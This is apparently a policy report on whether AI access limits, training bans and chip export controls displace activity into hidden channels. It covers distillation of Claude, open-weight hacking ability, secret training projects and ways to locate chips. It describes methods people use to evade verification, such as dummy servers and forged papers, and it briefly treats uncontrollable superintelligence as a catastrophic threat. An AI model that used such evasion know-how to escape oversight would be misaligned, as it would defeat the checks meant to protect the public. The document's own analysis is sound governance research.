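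The second campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, which helps explain why reviewing accounts one at a time is not enough. The rise between February and June does not prove that banned users came back in greater numbers, because the two accusations concern different companies.

A few thousand answers from one model can help train another. In a 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the traffic in the June case, 288,000 exchanges would still have got through, more than 50 times the number of answers the Shanghai team used. But that team was improving a model that was already strong, and companies would be unlikely to collect millions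 of exchanges if a few thousand worked as well.

Estimates of how much distillation matters come mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power.

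The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be true of future models, but a model already trained on Claude's outputs keeps what it learned even if Anthropic closes every account involved.

The regional block explains only part of this secrecy. A rival lab in a country without the block would also have to hide its distillation, because the providers' terms forbid it. The limits on chip sales to China probably add to the motive to distill. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team with little computing power reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. But the block does make the labs harder to pick out, because it mixes their requests with those of students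 and hobbyists who have no other way to use Claude.

The three agencies suggest that providers secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. Users who don't know they've been caught have no reason to move, so this might displace less activity than a ban. But The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never find out.

### Open-weight models

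Several of the accused companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, so whatever those models learned from Claude is available to people outside China. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers of such models cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the models. Users can also remove the models' safeguards. In a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports.

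People who switch to an open-weight model can sometimes still be monitored, because many use these models through a hosting company, which could check requests as OpenAI does. But someone with a serious reason to hide can run the model privately.

An access limit protects for longer when open-weight models are further behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general ability and hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking exercises, as does a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder describes. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions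 developers cannot see in advance.

| Source | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The general lag is therefore three or four months on the most common measures, but the private tests suggest that these measures overstate how well open models perform. The lag also changes quickly. yaroslavvb finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap about a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. The two sources use different tests, but a single strong release can remove months of protection.

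Open-weight models lag about half a year behind closed models at hacking. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, an open-weight model would match it in October or November. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight models might not match it that soon.

Uren overstated the case in June by arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had made limits on Mythos pointless. People without access stay about half a year behind as long as closed models keep improving and the lag holds. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to equal its estimate of the lag. So at any given time, the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

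Attackers can make up some of the difference by spending more. In the same study, letting one closed model process five times as much text raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If open-weight models benefit as much, a patient attacker could more than offset the lag. The extra work would also be affordable, since AISI estimates that a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

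### Models that only their developers use

A developer can still use a model internally when its release is limited. The most important uses of the strongest models, such as helping to build the next generation, may then happen where customers and independent researchers cannot see them. This is more a loss of visibility than displacement, because developers already use new models internally before release and the limit prolongs that period.

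The American order of June 2026 was an exception because, DW reports, it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Outsiders learned nothing from the order about how the other employees used the models.

Governments and independent evaluators can keep some of this work visible. AISI tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the state learns only about risks the developer has chosen to assess.

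Outside evaluators can look for others. On 5 November 2026, the non-profit METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, four days before the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to links in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). Evaluations that need a company's permission can't replace a legal duty to disclose, because the company that most needs scrutiny may refuse.

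### Whether the delay is worth it

Suppose that 100 people misuse a hosted model, and that banning them makes 70 give up and sends the other 30 to open-weight models. The ban backfires only if those 30 each do, on average, more than 3.3 times as much harm as before. If the two models are equally dangerous, this requires that the provider would have prevented more than 70% of the harm from these people had it let them stay. If the open-weight model lets them do only half as much damage, the figure rises to 85%. The 70–30 split is invented, but "mixed success" does not suggest that providers prevent that much harm.

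Supporters of limits expect most misusers to give up because they are unskilled. Qian's findings give reason to doubt this, because hobbyists buy access to Claude through middlemen who do the difficult part. But a middleman's customer who reaches Fable still faces its safeguards. Open-weight models can be used without safeguards, but they are less helpful to a beginner. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept up with a leading closed model until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. An expert might be able to continue from there, but a beginner probably could not. The lag between open-weight and closed models therefore protects best against the least skilled attackers, who are probably the most numerous but not the most dangerous.

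Against skilled attackers, restricting access mainly helps by giving defenders time to use the strongest models first. Anthropic has extended its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. If their security teams use Mythos to find a flaw and repair it within six months, an attacker who later gets a similar model cannot exploit that flaw.

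The repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or some of the flaws they find will become easier to exploit during the delay.

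Better defences also help against attackers whom access limits don't affect. *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, from Princeton Engineering, describes a 2024 article in *Science* in which Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that email filters and secure browsers do more against phishing than restricting AI models would. They found little evidence that open models added much to the risk from closed models and search engines. The hacking results of 2026 make that finding out of date for cyberattacks. But they strengthen the argument for defences, because defenders now have only months before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

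## Limits on AI training and the risk of secret projects

A limit on who may use an AI model does not stop its developer from training a stronger one. Some people therefore want governments to pause, cap or ban the training of advanced AI. Their critics often reply that secret projects would take over the field.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objected that breaches would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few.

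Some supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humanity as a whole, accept part of the objection. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that wants such a ban, Leahy and Alfour oppose banning new data centres in the United States alone. They argue that American companies would build abroad instead, or spend the money on better algorithms for the data centres they already have. Most of this displaced activity would be visible.

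### The proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but let people keep using today's models.

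Under the plan, as MIRI explains in a reply to critics, developers would report every training run of more than 10²² operations and hand over the code so that inspectors could check it for unapproved methods. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip runs at 40% of that speed in practice, 16 chips would reach the threshold in 18 days and 100,000 chips in about four minutes. The rule would therefore cover projects far smaller than today's largest. MIRI admits that it does not yet have a precise definition of the research it wants to ban.

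Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw the publication of better AI algorithms, because limits on chips would fail if anyone could train a powerful model on a home computer. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they predict that a ban would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead of a halt. In this scenario, also called Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Companies would keep training stronger models there, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together, and would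 have to publish their research.

### What outsiders can observe

A large training run needs more than chips. The table shows what a project with 100,000 H100s would require, with server costs based on prices in the Super Micro case.

| Need | Rough amount | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $1.8 billion | Factory output and sales records that do not match |
| Power | 130 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes | Electricity use, new power lines |
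| Cooling | Nearly all of that power turns into heat | Cooling equipment, infrared images |
| Staff | Probably hundreds of specialists | Researchers who change jobs, insiders who talk |
| Money | Billions of dollars | Company accounts, government budgets |

Private groups already watch for some of these signs. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of the largest American data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that employees, contractors and local residents may also report a suspicious site.

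Physical signs are more reliable for detecting a site than for determining its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish data centres from other underground structures. It also cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many in a year or two, though the number has surely grown since.

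New chips are the easiest item to track because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. MIRI expects inspectors at the factories to account for effectively all new chips, although China is building its own supply chain. Brookings correctly noted that anyone can get some computing power, but acquiring 100,000 advanced chips in secret is more like acquiring centrifuge rotors than buying ordinary computers.

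### How large a hidden project could be

| Source | Computing power that might stay hidden |
|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but possible |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power |

MIRI calls its figure a guess. Koopmanschap and Barten put the upper limit at roughly a million chips, but say the exact figure depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information.

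The third estimate comes from a supplement to *Plan A*, which a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research. It is an 80% range for how much computing power China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The estimate is larger than the others mainly because *Plan A* describes a future with many more chips, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

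Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how soon outsiders would find a hidden data centre. Strong evidence of the Soviet germ-weapons programme took 18 years to emerge, and Iraq's secret nuclear work lasted about ten years. Neither government had to let inspectors into undeclared sites, and satellites were worse then. But a secret AI project might need only a few years to succeed.

### Five chances to expose a project

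Suppose that construction, electricity use, chip records, spending and insiders each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them exposes it that year is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of exposure is about 83%.

The signs that could expose a secret project are unlikely to be independent. Construction and electricity use depend on the same site, and an organisation careful enough to prevent one leak will probably prevent others. The government behind the project may control the power grid, the company records and the courts that are supposed to protect whistleblowers.

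| Situation | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent signals | 83% | 99.5% |
| Five signals that work like three independent ones | 66% | 96% |
| Five signals that always succeed or fail together | 30% | 66% |
| One state controls all five and cuts each chance to 5% | 23% | 54% |
| One state controls all five and blocks them | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that each year brings a new chance of exposing a secret project, which may not be true. If 30% of projects are careless enough to be exposed within a year and the others never make a revealing mistake, waiting three years exposes no more projects than waiting one.

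If the suspected government can block three of the signals but foreign governments collect the other two themselves, the chance of exposure in a year is 51%. Two sources that the suspected government cannot influence are therefore more useful than five that it can, which is a reason to prefer satellites and spies to records that it supplies.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests setting up anonymous channels for whistleblowers and running sting operations to catch researchers and chip owners who are willing to join a secret project. Under its proposal, world leaders would also declare that taking part is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. These measures should work well against companies, but against a government they depend on employees trusting a foreign or international body to protect them, and few scientists in the Soviet programme took that risk.

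Exposing a secret project also does not by itself stop it. MIRI's plan allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of AI infrastructure. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after its nuclear plants were bombed. An attack on a data centre might similarly leave outsiders knowing less about any chips that survived.

### Why secret work would be slower

A secret project can recruit only people who are willing to break the law or whose government orders them to. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If a ban deterred 99.9% of each group, 5 of the staff and 70 of the attendees would remain. Those remaining would not be a random sample, since some people in the industry say openly that they would continue whatever the risk.

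A reader of MIRI's reply asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring people with the necessary knowledge and buying up unwanted chips. MIRI answered that few people have that knowledge, that governments would work hard to keep chips away from cartels, and that chips would still have lawful buyers, who could use them to run existing models. This is a good answer for cartels, but it doesn't help much with governments, which can employ thousands of scientists without breaking their own laws, as the Soviet Union did in Biopreparat.

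Researchers in hiding also cannot share results. For this reason, one supporter of a ban wrote on a discussion forum that they would be overjoyed if all AI research went underground. Each breakthrough builds on earlier ones, so an isolated team would have to make all of them itself.

Suppose that 50 equally good teams would each take ten years, on average, to make the next breakthrough. If they work separately and publish what they find, the first success comes after about ten weeks, and five successive breakthroughs take about a year. A team working alone would need about 50 years for all five. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI able to build smarter AI could be five breakthroughs away, or only one. If it is one, the lone team would need about ten years. The example exaggerates the gap, because a secret government project would pick better people than average and learn something from leaks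 and spies.

Limited computing power would also slow a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio applies to a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the usual computing power would be 36 times slower. An explosion that takes six months in the open would then take 18 years in hiding, or 6 to 32 years using the ends of the range. This fits the Plan A team's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

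That estimate depends on when the deal starts. Members of the team say that hidden projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI had automated AI research, because those projects would then start with AI systems capable of doing the research. MIRI's argument about scarce experts has the same weakness, because it assumed that people still did nearly all the research, and AI now does a growing share of it at the leading companies.

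### Better algorithms and missing chips

According to CFG, a European think tank, algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power it needed the year before. Leahy and Alfour give the example of the language model GPT-2, which may have cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, while an equivalent now costs about $73. That is a 590-fold reduction in roughly seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Algorithms account for only part of this reduction because hardware also became cheaper, so CFG's rate may be too high for small models.

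Satellite images are much less useful for projects that use less than about 10 megawatts. The next table shows how soon a project that needs 130 megawatts today would need only 10. The first row includes the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips. The last row uses MIRI's guess that algorithms would improve at a third of their present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them.

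| What improves | Yearly reduction in power needed | Time to reach 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips at recent rates | 4.8-fold | 1.6 years |
| Algorithms only, at the recent rate | 3-fold | 2.3 years |
| Algorithms only, at a third of that rate | 1.4-fold | 7 years |

A limit on chips alone would therefore become hard to enforce within two or three years, at least for models as capable as those that 100,000 H100s can train today. Limiting research as well might delay this until the early 2030s.

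Limiting research is harder, however. MIRI cites an early study of recent AI innovations in which about two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Thorough chip controls would have prevented only about a third of them. But MIRI argues that researchers often have to test an idea at large scale before they can rely on it, and inspectors could prevent such tests on the chips they monitor.

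The history of encryption suggests that a ban on publishing algorithms would be hard to sustain. The United States classified encryption as a munition in 1954. In the 1990s a programmer put a strong encryption program on the internet for free, a federal court ruled that source code is protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Nuclear secrets were easier to protect, partly because a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. AI algorithms fall somewhere between these two cases, because they need chips to run but need fewer each year.

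Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project would get every new algorithm. Plan A accepts this because it would have legal projects improve mainly by using more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. It would also steer research towards methods that work only at large scale. If someone found an algorithm that trained dangerous AI on a university's computers, Plan A would fail sooner than MIRI's plan, because everyone would learn of the algorithm at once.

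Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is above the top of MIRI's range for the chips that would escape monitoring worldwide. Most of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it cooperated. But if that government were cheating, it would have a large stock of chips for which the United States lacks complete records.

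Hidden chips also wear out. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast, but if a fifth failed each year, only about a third would be left after five years. Better algorithms could make up for the loss. Even if algorithms improved at a third of their recent rate, each remaining chip would become 44% more effective every year, so the chips' combined effective computing power would grow by about 15% a year.

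### Whether governments would cheat

A government has less reason to cheat on a treaty if it expects to be among the victims. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, with a superintelligence that nobody can control, which would kill its builders along with everyone else.

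This argument works only on leaders who believe it, and even they might secretly train a model somewhat stronger than the treaty allows, planning to stop before the point they consider dangerous. If both governments did this and one misjudged that point, the treaty would fail even though neither wanted a superintelligence.

Governments have given up tempting technologies before. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. English investors also avoided mechanised sawmills for a long time because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

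A list like this is a biased sample. It probably misses many cases of restraint, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. It may also include programmes that continued in secret. An observer in 1978 would have listed Soviet germ weapons as a case of successful restraint. Some of the projects were too expensive or impractical, so they are weak evidence of whether governments can resist a technology that works.

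AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many of the abandoned weapons would have required years of spending before they became useful, and a single government agency often controlled the work. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies in several countries develop it. The historical cases are a good reason to reject the idea that a powerful technology is bound to be built, but they are a poor basis for predicting the effects of an AI treaty.

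### Whether secret work would be more dangerous

A secret project would have no outside testers, and its staff could not ask other laboratories for help when something went wrong. At Sverdlovsk, secrecy kept local doctors from learning what their patients had inhaled. Staff on a secret project might also rush their work because they feared discovery.

Suppose that half of the world's AI computing power goes to research and development, as Plan A assumes for 2029, and that a ban ends all of this work except a hidden project using 1.4% of the world total. By the break-even calculation, the ban would backfire only if each unit of hidden work did more than 50 / 1.4, or about 36, times as much harm as a unit of open work. Even if secrecy itself made the work five times as dangerous, the ban would make things worse only if authorities were already preventing at least 86% of the harm from open work.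 Nothing suggests that governments have that much control over AI companies now.

But the calculation treats harm as proportional to computing power, which may be wrong for superintelligence. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the important quantity is the chance that any project builds one. A ban would probably still lower that chance for many years, because the hidden project would be much slower than the companies it replaced. This benefit would shrink as algorithms improved, and if the ban lasted for decades, the least careful developer could be the first to build superintelligence.

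Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little, because legal companies would have far more computing power and better models. Under a proposal to stop AI development, the same chips could give a government a real advantage. However, Plan A lets the number of legal chips keep growing, and if the deal collapsed, governments could quickly use them for the research the deal had held back. In a critique of Plan A, the researcher Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder". Plan A proposes to reduce the risk by building new data centres where the rival country could destroy them if the deal broke down.

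Under a halt, governments would gradually lose their sense of what a hidden project could do. MIRI has considered letting an international authority run a closely supervised project with as many chips as the authority thinks a secret project might have. The authority would learn how far a secret project could get, but only by building the dangerous system itself. MIRI has not taken a position on whether the authority should do this.

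## How to design AI restrictions that displace less

No restriction stops everyone, but governments can choose rules that leave evaders fewer places to go and make their moves easier to notice. Most of the practical tools for restricting AI focus on chips, because a chip always has a physical location.

### Restrict what is hardest to replace

A restriction displaces least when it covers the input with the fewest substitutes, which in AI is probably the advanced chip or the machines that make it. Methamphetamine producers found a substitute for each ingredient that governments controlled. Libya, however, had a large stock of centrifuge parts when it ended its nuclear programme, but no working plant because it had no rotors.

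Controls need to cover more than one company's chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Tracking Nvidia's products would not reveal such a purchase, so TSMC also has to check who its customers are. The proposed MATCH Act would go further up the supply chain by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

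Allied countries would bear much of the bill's cost. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML expects to earn about 20% of this year's revenue in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators have already replaced a proposed ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

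Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, it takes just over two years to make up for a tenfold cut in chips. But developers with more chips can use the same algorithms, so controls may preserve a lead even after they no longer keep restricted developers from reaching a particular capability. Chatham House recommends adding limits on large training runs, the use of finished models and cloud access, since evading all of these is harder than evading one.

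### Close the next route at the same time

The American exemption for blister packs of cold medicine and Sri Lanka's first pesticide bans each left an obvious substitute on sale. Officials could avoid some of these gaps by working out what buyers would switch to and restricting the cheapest alternatives on the same day.

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, tries to limit displacement. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The chip rule of November 2026 is less complete because it leaves open the route through India. When a rule lists risky countries, smugglers can see which other countries to use instead. A requirement attached to the chip itself avoids this problem because it applies wherever the chip goes.

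Wider rules affect more honest buyers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier this year, just before the United States tightened the rules there. Allies also need time to plan. Chatham House complains that Washington has made planning difficult by dropping its worldwide licensing rule and allowing some H200 sales while Congress pushed for tighter controls.

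### Keep a lawful, recorded channel open

A buyer with a legal option has less reason to hide, and the seller's records show what the buyer is doing. Licensed chip sales work this way, as do AI models that developers offer only to approved users. But a legal option also supplies some of what the restriction was meant to withhold, so it is worthwhile only if it replaces enough hidden activity.

Suppose the owner of a supervised data centre can prevent 60% of the harm that customers would do with rented chips. A hundred rented chips then do as much harm as 40 smuggled ones. Allowing the rentals reduces harm if they replace more than 40 smuggled chips, and increases it if they replace fewer. A company that sells chips outright to China can prevent almost no harm after delivery, so 100 legally sold chips would have to replace nearly 100 smuggled ones. This is a strong reason to prefer supervised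 rentals to sales.

Nobody knows how many smuggled chips a legal channel replaces. The H200 licences could have helped answer this, but Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal. The AI Overwatch Act would narrow the legal channel further by restricting remote access.

### How a signal's delay shows where a chip is

Khan's suppliers and the alleged chip smugglers both exploited the fact that sellers lose track of goods after delivery. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared ways to locate chips after sale and found delay-based checks the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

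A delay-based check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies that chip, and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. In optical fibre, signals travel about 200 km per millisecond, according to *AI Compute Governance*. Because the signal has to go there and back, a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* km away, or 100*t* km if the signal travelled through fibre.

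Take a landmark server in southern Malaysia, about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan:

| Reply time | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Is the chip outside China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Unknown |

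Any reply within 13.3 milliseconds (4,000 km divided by 300 km per millisecond) rules out Hainan and everywhere beyond it. With several landmark servers, investigators can narrow the location further by finding the area that fits all the delays, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest owner can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it. A fast reply so proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or a bad connection. A useful rule therefore has to make owners prove that their chips are in a permitted place, rather than make officials prove that they are not.

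Precision depends on how close the chip is to landmark servers. The same paper located one chip to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but another only to within 298 km because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median precision of about 60 miles (97 km) and considers this enough to identify the right country almost every time. That precision is less reassuring for Hanoi, which is under 150 km from the Chinese border, so countries next to China need more landmarks.

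Those landmarks are cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' built-in software, which is also needed, might cost less than $1 million. By comparison, the company at the centre of the Super Micro case bought $2.5 billion of servers.

A smuggler could also try to extract the secret key and put it in another device in a permitted country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in how it behaves, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. More simply, a smuggler could unplug the chip or block the check. The owner then has to explain the missing chip, and officials know which one it is and who bought it.

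### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for monitoring chips in data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that a small program on the customer's servers records which chips are there and whether they are working properly. The tool uses these records and signal delays to estimate the chips' location.

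On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's count, though many of the rest belong to large American companies that are unlikely to smuggle them.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists what Nvidia has not specified, including the start date, the chip models and the consequences for companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older H100s and H200s. Researchers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, so Nvidia could probably extend tracking to them.

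Smugglers also have an obvious way around the requirement. A front company can say that it wants the servers for its own business rather than to rent out, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could cover every type of buyer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May of that year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. By the same deadline, the department would also have to require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism shows signs of tampering or cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries.

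The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the options include location checks by signal delay and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. If the department chose only audits and announced them in advance, smugglers could again fill the racks with dummy servers. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also criticises the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. Stronger ones might take four years under the March version, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. A central record of every exported chip's location and user is optional.

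The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible.

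By then the bill was close to passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but by 4 December it had not released the final text of this one. If the March deadlines survive and the bill becomes law this month, the first mechanisms could be due as late as December 2027.

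Opponents worry that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei. China's government has already questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its objection to adding the three bills to the defence package. Transformer replies that delay-based checks do not need a kill switch or expose the data on the chip. The remaining privacy concern is that a register of chip locations would reveal companies' investments and attract foreign spies. Few customers should switch while Huawei's chips are much worse than Nvidia's, but more could do so as Huawei's improve.

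### Checks that are hard to stage

Location checks don't work while a chip is boxed or on a ship, so officials need other methods too. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate several methods that governments could introduce within about a year. The last column gives a possible response to each.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | How a smuggler might get around it |
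|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forge them |
| Video inspection | Medium | Stage the scene or generate the video with AI |
| On-site inspection | High | Install dummy servers |
| Signal delay | High | Divert the chips before anyone installs them |
| Random return requests | High | Claim that the chips broke or got lost |

In a random return request, an auditor picks serial numbers and tells the owner to send back those chips at short notice. A few requests can expose a large diversion, and they interrupt only a few of an honest owner's machines. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If those 50,000 had left the company, five random requests would have had a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. If they were only in storage, Megaspeed could have returned the requested chips and cleared its name sooner.

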